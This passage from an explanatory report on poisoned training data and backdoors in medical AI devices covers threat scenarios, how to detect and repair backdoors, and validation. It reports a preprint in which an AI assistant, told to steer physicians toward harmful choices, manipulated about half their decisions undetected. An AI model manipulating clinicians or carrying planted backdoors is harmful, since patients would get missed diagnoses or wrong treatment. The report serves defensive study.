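| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | An insider alters 300 to 500 past records, so that certain groups get lower priority | More than 1 year | Low |
| Foundation model sold to 50 to 200 institutions | A state, a rival or an employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples at the supplier | More than 1 year | Medium |

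All eight are invented, and a medium rating means that researchers have made a similar attack work elsewhere, not that an attack is fairly likely. For the X-ray reader, Abtahi and colleagues rely on their own analysis of hospital workflow and on two non-medical studies of backdoors, which, as explained earlier, are weak evidence about errors on ordinary patients.

The scenario with recruited patients is probably harder to carry out than its authors suggest. Their cost estimate of $20,000 to $200,000 is based on payments of $100 to $400 per recruit, and leaves out the people needed to organise the visits and any medical bills. Several hundred recruits would also have to keep the secret through 12 to 18 months of visits and until the hospital retrains its models.

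The foundation-model scenario deserves more attention because a single successful attack would affect every customer. Abtahi and colleagues compare it with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before the company distributed it to thousands of organisations. That attack is good evidence that a trusted supplier can unknowingly pass on tampered software, but it doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive when each customer adapts the model. The experiments described in the previous section gave mixed results on that question.

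The detection times are also only estimates. Abtahi and colleagues say they derived them from expert judgement, although one sentence in their summary of results lists 6 to 12 months among the empirical findings. Their abstract calls that range common, but it applies to only two of the eight scenarios. One estimate is shorter and five are longer. For crisis triage, the table in their article gives more than a year, while the text gives 6 to 12 months after the event. A manufacturer could still reasonably plan for an attack that lasts a year, for example by keeping old models and provenance records for longer than that.

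### Incidents and known weaknesses

Abtahi and colleagues present no confirmed case of a poisoned clinical device, and none of the real-world poisonings described in the first section involved a clinical device.

A lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Suppose that attackers had poisoned *k* devices and that each attack had a chance *d* of becoming publicly known. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

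(1 − *d*)^*k*

If ten devices were poisoned and each had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance that none would be discovered is about 0.1%. If each had a 5% chance of being discovered, it is 60%. The absence of discovered attacks therefore counts against there having been many conspicuous attacks, but is compatible with a few subtle ones.

*d* is probably low. A poisoned device makes the same kinds of error as an imperfect one, and a hospital that notices a missed tumour has no access to the training data. The manufacturer has access but has little reason to suspect an attack, and may not want to publicise one.

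Public incident reports are also a poor guide to causes. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) found more than 1,460 adverse events involving machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024 in FDA's databases of reported medical device problems. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. The next largest group, 295 reports, didn't specify a problem, and another 103 concerned false negatives, in which the device missed something.

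Mitra and colleagues don't include tampering in their list of problem types. If a poisoned device missed a tumour and someone reported it, the report would probably be counted with the other false negatives. In one report from 2024, the LINQ II heart monitor's AI software dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. A description like that isn't enough to tell whether the error was ordinary or planted. Mitra and colleagues caution that finding the root cause of such events takes an in-depth investigation.

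Errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Radiology devices make up 76.5% of the machine-learning devices that FDA has authorised, but only 39.1% of the adverse events. They may be more reliable, or their errors may be harder to notice. Users of the Dario glucose meter could compare its readings with those of another meter or a hospital, and several reports describe discrepancies between them, but a patient whose tumour was missed has nothing to compare the result with.

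Recalls provide clearer evidence of cause because the manufacturer has to give a reason. Dario recalled software on 126,271 units because it could record the same glucose reading twice. Another recall covered 828 CT scanners with software faults that could distort images or mislabel their orientation. Manufacturers issued the security recalls in response to weaknesses rather than known attacks. One covered more than 64,000 insulin pumps because someone nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery.

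Weaknesses of this kind are common. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of 966 medical products that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of which had publicly available exploit code. They also reviewed 15 machine-learning devices themselves and judged 11 open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds the model false inputs while it is in use. An attacker could reach the breast-cancer detector MammoScreen through the hospital's image archive, and IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, through a camera supplied with a computer running Windows 7.

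This review compared the devices' components with published vulnerabilities and did not test any attacks. It covered false inputs during use, not poisoned training data. However, if an archive also supplies training scans, a serious weakness in it exposes both the device's inputs and its training data.

Some of the same researchers have built a tool to search for such weaknesses while a device is still being designed. The tool, described in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), automates part of STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the harm to be prevented and works backwards. For a device that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue, the harm might be that a patient with a collapsed lung deteriorates while waiting. The dangerous situation is an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue, and the unsafe action is a missing alert. The analyst then looks for ways an attacker could prevent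 the alert, and for a rule that would limit the damage, such as a maximum waiting time for every scan.

SAMD extracts the names of technologies, such as Bluetooth, from a device's documents. It looks up the ten most recent published vulnerabilities for each, uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, and generates possible attack scenarios from the rest. Hallajiyan and colleagues tried it on five FDA-cleared products: d-Nav (insulin doses), ABMD (bone density), IDx-DR, KIDScore D3 (embryos in fertility treatment) and Oxehealth Vital Signs (pulse and breathing, measured by camera).

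All the technologies that SAMD identified were correct, as were 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it linked to them. A language model scored the attack scenarios at 95.3% for accuracy. These figures measure the tool's performance, not the security of the five products. The first two measure precision, which accounts for false alarms but not for anything the tool missed. SAMD looks only at the ten latest vulnerabilities, so it could miss an older one that a hospital never repaired. A manufacturer could use the scenarios as a checklist, but they don't show that anyone could carry out the attacks.

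### How many patients one attack could harm

The following figures are invented. A hospital takes 100,000 scans a year, of which 500 show cancer. The device that reads them has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses 50 of the cancers. One group of patients accounts for 20 of the 500 cancers. After an update trained on poisoned data, sensitivity falls to 40% in that group and stays at 90% for everyone else. The device used to miss 2 of the group's 20 cancers and now misses 12.

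Across all patients, the device now misses 60 cancers instead of 50, and its overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88%. Whether the 10 additional errors harm anyone depends first on whether a clinician finds the cancer anyway. If *n* is the number of cancers in the group, *s* the old sensitivity, *s′* the new one, and *c* the share of the additional misses that clinicians catch, then

additional cancers that everyone misses = *n* × (*s* − *s′*) × (1 − *c*)

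| Share that clinicians catch | Additional cancers missed per year, one hospital | Additional cancers missed per year, 50 such hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50 |
| 80% | 2 | 100 |
| 50% | 5 | 250 |
| 0% | 10 | 500 |

The last column matters to the manufacturer because every hospital that installs the update gets the same fault. A single hospital would hardly notice an attack that made it miss one or two diagnoses a year, but across 50 hospitals the same attack could delay treatment for as many as 100 people a year.

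Not every missed cancer leads to a death, because some patients will have another scan soon enough for treatment to work just as well. To estimate the harm, a hospital would need to know how long the diagnosis is delayed and how the delay affects patients with that type of cancer.

The value of *c* may also vary with the kind of error. The cancers that an untampered device misses tend to be hard to see, and clinicians probably miss many of them too. A poisoned device may miss obvious tumours, which a radiologist who examines the scan carefully should find. But an attacker who understands this could make the device miss faint tumours instead.

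The clinicians' catch rate affects how long the attack lasts as well as how much harm it does. The hospital can count disagreements between clinicians and the device, but it learns of cancers that both missed only after the patients return with symptoms or have another scan. In half a year, the group would have 10 cancers, and the poisoned device would miss about 6. A device that still had 90% sensitivity would miss 6 or more out of 10 only about once in 7,000 such periods. Six months of cases would therefore be enough to raise suspicion, provided that the hospital learned about all 10 cancers and looked at this group separately.

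### Whether clinicians would catch the errors

The protection clinicians provide depends on how they use the device's output. qXR-Detect is meant for clinicians who read the X-ray themselves. Annalise's pneumothorax device only reorders the queue, so a missed case should still reach a radiologist, though perhaps too late. If a hospital let a device clear scans without anyone reading them, *c* would be zero.

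Even a clinician who looks at every case may be swayed by bad advice. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a randomised experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. They used an AI assistant to work through anonymised cases of intensive-care patients with brain injuries or other neurological conditions. The assistant always ran on the same underlying model, but one set of instructions had it give advice in line with expert consensus and the other had it try to steer the physicians towards harmful choices. The physicians didn't know about the two sets of instructions.

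| Result | Aligned advice | Advice steered towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2.0% | 49.4% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The first row uses the more exact percentages given in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a commentary on the preprint by the physician Hudes. The experiment covered 2,485 targeted decisions, or about 11 per physician. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the steered advice, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and only two physicians suspected that it was manipulating them.

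The size of the effect makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is between bad advice and good advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of the good advice. The cases were also simulated. Physicians may be more careful with real patients, and in a hospital they have colleagues, nurses and further tests to correct them, but they would also have less time.

The result applies most directly to products that give written advice. The assistant could give reasons and was trying to persuade. An image reader usually returns only a score or a mark on the scan, which is much less persuasive. The radiologist also has the image and can look for the tumour without relying on the device. It would therefore be wrong to use 49.4% in the formula above as the share of errors that radiologists fail to catch.

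An image reader's error could be harder to catch than written advice to give the wrong drug. The advice gives the physician a specific claim to question, but when a poisoned image reader misses a tumour, nothing appears on the screen. The clinician has to find the tumour without a prompt, and may search less carefully because the device found nothing. Software that drafts a whole radiology report is an intermediate case, since its report can miss a finding but include a confident sentence saying that the lungs are clear.

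Training clinicians to use AI doesn't seem to fully protect them from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions available to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

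A more relevant test for a device that reads images would use old scans with confirmed cancers. Radiologists would read some scans with the device's correct marks, some with the marks removed as if the device had found nothing, and some without the device. The share of cancers they found in the second set would give a direct estimate of *c*. Comparing that share with the share found in the third set would show whether the absence of marks made them less careful. The test would put no patient at risk, and a manufacturer could run it separately for obvious and faint tumours.

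### Whether ordinary faults and ransomware should come first

A hospital with a limited budget could reasonably object that poisoning is the wrong thing to worry about. The incident reports already include hundreds of poor images and software faults. Criminals can also make more money by using the weaknesses in image archives and old operating systems to deploy ransomware, which locks a hospital's systems until it pays. Chang and colleagues mention a case in which malware prevented Illinois hospitals from submitting insurance claims to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An intruder who poisons a training set has to wait months and has no obvious way to make money from it.

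The harm calculation supports this objection if attacks are rare. If clinicians at the 50 hospitals above catch half of the additional misses, the fault leads to 250 missed diagnoses a year. Suppose that the yearly chance of a successful poisoning is 1 in 1,000, and that of an ordinary fault with the same effect, such as a badly handled change of scanner, is 1 in 10. The expected number of missed diagnoses is then 0.25 a year from poisoning and 25 from ordinary faults. A precaution that works only against poisoning could prevent at most 0.25 missed diagnoses a year, so a manufacturer would do better to spend the money on preventing ordinary faults.

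But the conclusion depends on the two chances, which are invented. If the chance of poisoning were 1 in 20, the expected loss would be 12.5 diagnoses. The example also assumes that both kinds of fault affect the same patients. Unlike an ordinary fault, a poisoning attack can target a group on which the manufacturer rarely tests the device and a type of tumour that clinicians often overlook.

Ransomware is also easier to notice than poisoning. When it locks a device, the hospital knows at once and can go back to reading scans without it, whereas a poisoned device keeps giving answers that look normal. Hypothetically, a criminal could combine the two by claiming to have altered some of a manufacturer's training scans and demanding money to reveal which ones. A manufacturer without hashes of the original files couldn't tell whether the claim was true, and might have to withdraw the device even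 if no one had altered the data.

Many precautions serve more than one purpose, so the choice is less stark than the objection suggests. Measuring sensitivity separately for each patient group and scanner can reveal both ordinary and planted faults. A rehearsed plan for working without the device is useful after a ransomware attack, a software failure or a suspected poisoning. Repairing the weaknesses in an image archive makes it harder for criminals to lock the scans and for anyone to alter those that go to a manufacturer. Hospitals should put these precautions first.

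A manufacturer has more reason to pay for protection against poisoning in particular. It controls the training data, its customers have no access to that data, and one mistake can affect all of them. Some measures, such as recording a hash for every file and having a second person approve each release, cost little compared with collecting and labelling a million scans. A specialised search for backdoors is harder to justify for every product, and makes most sense where the manufacturer has built on someone else's model or where patients would depend on the device's answer without a clinician examining the scan.

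## Screening training data and models for tampering

A manufacturer can make its training data hard to tamper with, and it can search the data and the finished model for signs of tampering. It should start with prevention, because checking whether a file has changed gives a definite answer, while searching for poisoned images produces false alarms and misses some attacks.

### Controlling who can change the data

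Few accounts should be able to add, change or delete training data, and none should be able to edit both the images and their labels. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also recommends background checks for staff who work on sensitive systems.

Hashes reveal changes to a file, but an intruder who can edit both the file and the list of hashes can replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. The hospital signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and the manufacturer checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

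De-identification complicates both methods because removing the patient's name changes the file, so the hash recorded at the scanner no longer matches the exported copy. The hospital can take a separate hash of the pixels alone, which stays the same unless de-identification also blacks out text in the image. Otherwise it has to record one hash before the change and another after it, and sign both.

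The provenance record should list the hospital and scanner that each image came from, who exported and labelled it, and who changed it later. This doesn't prevent tampering, but if a labeller turns out to be dishonest, the manufacturer can find every label that person entered.

| Control | What it stops or reveals | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Changes by anyone without the right account | False entries by authorised staff, or by someone with a stolen password |
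| Hashes | Changes made after the hash was recorded | Earlier changes, or an intruder who can rewrite the list of hashes |
| Digital signatures | Changes by anyone without the private key | False data that the hospital itself signs |
| Provenance record | Files with no known origin; the extent of a known attack | A false entry under a real name |
| Independent relabelling of a sample | False labels among the sampled images | False labels outside the sample; altered images with correct labels |

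Access limits, hashes, signatures and provenance records all fail against an authorised insider. For example, a technician whose job includes entering findings could mark a scan that shows a tumour as healthy. The technician's account has permission to do this, the hospital hashes and signs the record after the false entry, and the provenance record correctly names the technician. Berghoff and colleagues similarly point out that even a trustworthy outside supplier can pass on a dataset that somebody has already poisoned.

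Independent relabelling can catch the technician because a second person looks at the scan. That person shouldn't see the old label or know who entered it. Sampling each supplier's images separately works better than sampling the whole set.

Relabelling doesn't work against clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker alters an image but leaves its label intact. Looking for odd images works badly too. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

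### Spectral signatures

Software can search a whole training set for tampering, including changes too faint for a person to see. Two well-known checks use the model's features, the list of numbers that one of its last layers calculates for each image. A small trigger is hard to detect in raw pixels because they vary so much from image to image. But it has a large effect on the features, because a model that has learned a backdoor relies on the trigger.

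Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following check:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label and calculate the features *rᵢ* of each image and their average *r̄*.
3. Centre the features by subtracting the average from each list.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the centred features vary most.
5. Give each image the score *sᵢ* = ((*rᵢ* − *r̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
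6. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

A simplified calculation shows why poisoned images tend to score high. Suppose that a share *ε* of the class is poisoned and that the poisoned and clean groups lie a distance *d* apart along *v*. The average lies closer to the larger group, at a distance *εd* from the clean images and (1 − *ε*)*d* from the poisoned ones. If the variation within each group is ignored, the scores are

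clean images: *ε*²*d*²

poisoned images: (1 − *ε*)²*d*²

A poisoned image scores 361 times as high as a clean one when 5% of the images in the class are poisoned, but the scores are equal when 50% are, so the check can't be used to find the poisoned images at that level.

In practice, variation within the groups also matters. Tran and colleagues proved that the check separates the groups reliably if *ε* is below one half and

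*d*² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

where *d* is now the distance between the groups' averages and *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. With 5% poisoned, *d* must be at least 11 times *σ*, and with 0.25% poisoned, 49 times. The check may also work when the groups are closer together than this, but the formula suggests that a very small poisoned share is hard to find.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small everyday photographs in ten equal classes. They added 250 or 500 photographs with a false label and a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. The check left ten or fewer poisoned images in place in 14 of the 16 main runs, and 57 of 250 in the worst run. The retrained models gave the attacker's chosen label to images with the mark about as rarely as a clean model did, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 92% and 93%.

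The method discards many clean images. It removes one and a half times as many images as the attacker is assumed to have added, and it does this for every label because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. For 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. CIFAR-10 is large enough to lose that many, but a medical dataset with only 300 scans of a rare disease would lose all of those scans.

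Medical classes often mix several conditions, which might hide a group of poisoned images. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, and the check still removed almost all the poisoned images. This is only mildly reassuring, because the merged class had as many cats as dogs, whereas an unusual form of a disease may make up 1% of a class.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures, along with checks on incoming data, as the main defence against their hypothetical attack on a chest X-ray reader. But the experiments by Tran and colleagues don't support this recommendation, because the hypothetical attack poisons a far smaller share of the training data than they tested and uses no visible mark.

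### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same kind of features. Its check assumes that a model classifies genuine healthy scans and scans with a trigger as healthy for different reasons, so the two kinds of scan should form separate groups.

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the features from its last hidden layer for every image.
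2. Sort the images by label and condense each list of features to about ten numbers.
3. Divide each class into two groups with k-means, a program that places two centre points, assigns each image to the nearer one and adjusts the points until the groups stop changing.
4. Decide whether either group looks poisoned.

The last step, deciding whether a group has been tampered with, is the hardest because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. The most reliable method Chen and colleagues tried was to train another model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the images are labelled "healthy" but the new model classifies most of them as pneumonia, the labels are probably false. A faster method is to treat an unusually small group as suspect, though clean classes sometimes split as unevenly as 30% to 70%.

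A person can also inspect the groups. In a test with road signs, a mosaic of one group labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a sticky note on them. A radiologist could review a suspect group of X-rays the same way, and would spot a shared mark much more easily than by viewing those images one at a time among thousands of others.

The check worked almost perfectly in the original tests. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for grouping by raw pixels. It made no errors on the road signs or on a set of film reviews. But these attacks all used false labels and fairly conspicuous triggers, and poisoned at least 10% of the class.

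Later results are less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of entirely clean images split into two groups more distinctly than sets containing triggered images.

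### Both checks on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) tested the two checks on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, with 4,708 images for training. Tamang added a small white square to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. Tamang repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and trained five models at each poisoning rate.

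The combined score gives equal weight to an image's spectral rank within its class and to whether clustering flagged it. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one.

| Images and share poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
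| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Most of the spectral check's apparent decline on X-rays as poisoning increases comes from ranking images within each class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, poisoned images make up 16% of the "normal" class. Even a perfect check would spread them over the top 16% of ranks in that class, and it would give equally high ranks to 16% of the clean pneumonia images in the other class. Perfect ranking would therefore produce AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 as the poisoning rate rises, almost exactly what Tamang measured.

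The combined score beats the spectral score, but there is little evidence that it beats clustering alone. Clustering gives each image a yes-or-no flag, so its AUROC is the average of the share of poisoned images it flags and the share of clean images it doesn't. When 10% of the X-rays were poisoned, clustering flagged 99.5% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the combined score.

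Both checks failed when 10% of the photographs were poisoned, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The attacker had added 5,000 false images to a class of 5,000, so half the class was poisoned. Tamang's version of clustering ignores the smaller group if it exceeds 35% of the class, which would explain why it flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why the spectral check failed, but the formula above suggests a possible reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both get the same score. A manufacturer could notice such a crude attack without either check, because the class has doubled in size.

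False alarms also differed between the two datasets. Clustering flagged none of the 4,708 clean X-rays in any of the five runs. It flagged none of the 50,000 clean photographs in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 of them in the other two. The runs differed only in their random starting point, and the cause of the false alarms is unknown. A manufacturer should therefore run such a check several times before relying on the result.

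These results show that the checks can find a white square in tiny X-rays. The study didn't test faint triggers, such as the altered frequencies in *FIBA*, or full-size images. Even at its lowest poisoning rate, almost 4% of the images in the normal class were poisoned (47, alongside 1,214 genuine ones).

### Cleaning data with verified examples

SAGE, which Han, Atefi and colleagues presented in October 2026, is meant to counter clean-label attacks. It needs a few images that an expert has confirmed to be clean or poisoned. The main tests used 22 such images, with 20 clean ones (two from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes) and two poisoned ones.

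The researchers first train a separate model on a different collection of photographs, so that images of the same kind get similar features. This model then compares every image in the suspect data with the verified ones. If *gⱼ* is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one, the estimated chance that image *i* is poisoned is

(the sum, over verified images *j*, of *wᵢⱼ* × *gⱼ*) / (the sum of *wᵢⱼ*)

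The weight *wᵢⱼ* grows rapidly with the similarity between the two images. SAGE discards an image if the result is 0.5 or more.

In the first set of tests, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images to make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the altered images on average, and the attack then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. SAGE also discarded about 270 to 510 clean images, at most about 1% of the clean data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's successes from six trials in 20 to two.

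SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. Four such attacks had success rates of 90% to 94% without a defence and 13% to 46% after cleaning with SAGE, which would still be unacceptable in a medical device. Activation clustering reduced the success rate of one attack to 4% but left the other three at 89% or more. FLARE, a competing method, did better against these three but discarded so much data that the models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

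The verified clean images have to cover every class. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. For a medical device, this suggests including verified examples of each rare disease and each type of scanner. Han, Atefi and colleagues didn't test SAGE on medical images and warn that it may do worse on them.

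A manufacturer would normally have images it knows are poisoned only after discovering an attack, so SAGE is better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to first detecting one. The images verified as clean must also contain no poisoned ones. In experiments that the researchers cite, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another defence perform worse than guessing.

### What false alarms do to rare diseases

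In an invented example, 250 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, and a check finds 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 1,995 | 2,220 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 97,755 | 97,780 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

Only about one flagged image in ten is poisoned. The check would also flag 2,000 images in a training set with no poisoning, so the number of flagged images is weak evidence of whether an attack has happened. In Tamang's tests on clean photographs, the false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 3.5% between runs. That variation would change the number of flagged images by far more than the difference between 2,000 for the clean set and 2,220 for the poisoned one.

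Provenance records make the results much more useful because they show which hospital supplied each image. If all 250 poisoned images came from a hospital that supplied 2,000 images, the check would flag 225 of the poisoned images and 35 of the hospital's 1,750 clean ones. That is 13% of the hospital's images, compared with 2% elsewhere. The manufacturer could then investigate that hospital instead of having experts review all 2,220 flagged images, which would take 74 hours at two minutes per image.

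Discarding every flagged image saves time, and losing 2% of the clean data will hardly affect the model's performance on common diseases, but it could remove much of the data on a rare one. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both flag images that differ from the rest of their class, as scans of a rare disease often do. Even if the average false-alarm rate is 2%, the rate could be 40% or 80% for a disease with only 100 images.

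The next table uses the formula for poisoned labels, *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). It assumes that the attacker took 250 scans that look like this rare disease and relabelled them as healthy, and that 100 genuine scans with the correct label remain. The check catches 225 of the 250 relabelled scans.

| Treatment of flagged images | Genuine scans left | False ones left | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
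|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 250 | 0.29 | Missed |
| Discarded; 2% of genuine scans flagged | 98 | 25 | 0.80 | Flagged |
| Discarded; 40% of genuine scans flagged | 60 | 25 | 0.71 | Flagged |
| Discarded; 80% of genuine scans flagged | 20 | 25 | 0.44 | Missed |

The check usually helps in this example, but in the last row it removes so many genuine scans that the 25 remaining false scans outnumber the genuine ones left. Even without an attack, a model that learns a disease from 20 scans instead of 100 will probably recognise it less well.

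A manufacturer should set flagged images aside instead of deleting them, and count them by disease, patient group and scanner. If a rare disease loses more than a few images, a specialist should read them again and return the genuine ones to the training set. The manufacturer can also train the model with and without the flagged images and compare the two versions on each rare disease. It should keep the images it excludes in case it later needs them as evidence.

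### Inspecting and repairing a finished model

A manufacturer that adopts an outside model may have no training data to screen, but it can search the model for a backdoor. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change to the input that forces one particular answer. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the search. For each possible answer, the program finds the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for images of every other class. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably the backdoor's trigger.

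To decide what counts as much smaller, the program calculates an anomaly index for each answer:

anomaly index = |size of change − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The index cannot reveal a backdoor in a device that answers only yes or no, such as a pneumothorax detector. With two answers, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. A tester would have to compare the sizes with those from a trusted model trained for the same purpose.

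The search can also raise false alarms. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), it sometimes finds a change that almost always makes the model give a particular answer, even though nobody has attacked that answer. In one case, the supposed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. In an X-ray model, the search might produce something that looks like a tumour, and a radiologist could recognise that this is not a sign of tampering.

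The search can also miss real backdoors. *Pick your Poison* reports that it sometimes settles on a poor solution and misses the small patches it was designed to find. The search is less effective against larger triggers, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), so a pattern spread over the whole image would probably be hard to find. Because it looks for a change that works on every other class, it may miss a trigger that works only on images of one disease.

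If the search finds the real trigger, the manufacturer can train the model on triggered images with correct labels until the trigger no longer affects its output. The repair works much less well if the recovered trigger differs from the real one.

A neural network consists of many small units. Pruning removes those that are almost inactive on clean images, because they may serve only the backdoor, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, pruned models and then trained them further on clean data. This stopped most backdoors that aimed at one particular wrong answer. When an attack aimed to make a road-sign model give any wrong answer, the method reduced the success rate only from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for pruning.

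Pruning can remove a unit that helps recognise a rare tumour, because that unit will also look inactive if the clean images used for the test include no such tumours. Before pruning a medical model, the manufacturer should make sure that these images cover every finding it claims the device can detect.

Clean fine-tuning on its own is another option, but in the experiments described earlier it removed some backdoors and left others largely intact.

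### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is roughly one that a computer could finish in a realistic time. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in such a time. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but digital signatures and much other security software also rely on them.

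A trainer can hide a backdoor in any model by building in a check for a digital signature in the input. With the private key, the trainer can produce inputs that pass the check and change the model's answer. A tester who lacks the key and can only send the model inputs and read its answers would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

A second result covers a tester who can read the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods that use randomly chosen features. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

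Screening may still be useful despite the theorem. Both results assume that the attacker trains the model, but someone who only adds poisoned scans to a dataset doesn't control the random numbers or how the model is built. The second result also doesn't cover every kind of deep network. Even a backdoor that can't be detected may be removable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

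The theorem means that a clean test result can't prove that an untrusted trainer was honest. A manufacturer gets better evidence by controlling the training. Berghoff and colleagues recommend recording the data, training program, settings and random starting values so that someone else can repeat the training. If the repeat produces the same weights, the model came from the recorded material. Someone other than the original trainer should also choose the random values, because a repeat with the same values would reproduce any tampering with them. A manufacturer that buys a finished model without its training data can't take either precaution.

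## Testing before release, monitoring in use and responding to suspected tampering

Screening misses some tampering, so a manufacturer also has to test the finished model for the damage tampering causes. Ordinary validation, which checks whether overall sensitivity and specificity are high enough, is poorly suited to this.

### How a compromised model passes validation

Suppose a test set contains 500 diseased cases, 20 of them from one patient group, as at the invented hospital above, and a new version trained on poisoned data performs worse in that group only.

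| Diseased cases | Detected by old version | Detected by new version |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 20 | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| Everyone else, 480 | 432 (90%) | 432 (90%) |
| All 500 | 450 (90%) | 440 (88%) |

The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% measured on 500 cases is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The overall fall of 2 points is within that margin, so a reviewer who sees only the bottom row has no reason to object. But chance is very unlikely to explain the group's result, because if the new version's true sensitivity in this group were still 90%, it would detect 8 or fewer of the 20 in only about one in 17 million such tests.

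Comparing the two versions patient by patient is more sensitive than comparing percentages. If the only differences are ten newly missed patients, the chance that all ten changes would go the same way is 1 in 512, and the manufacturer could notice this without knowing which group to look at. But retraining usually changes other answers too. If the new version also misses 15 other patients the old one caught and catches 15 the old one missed, there are 25 losses and 15 gains overall. A difference that large arises by chance about 15% of the time, even though the group itself still has ten losses and no gains.

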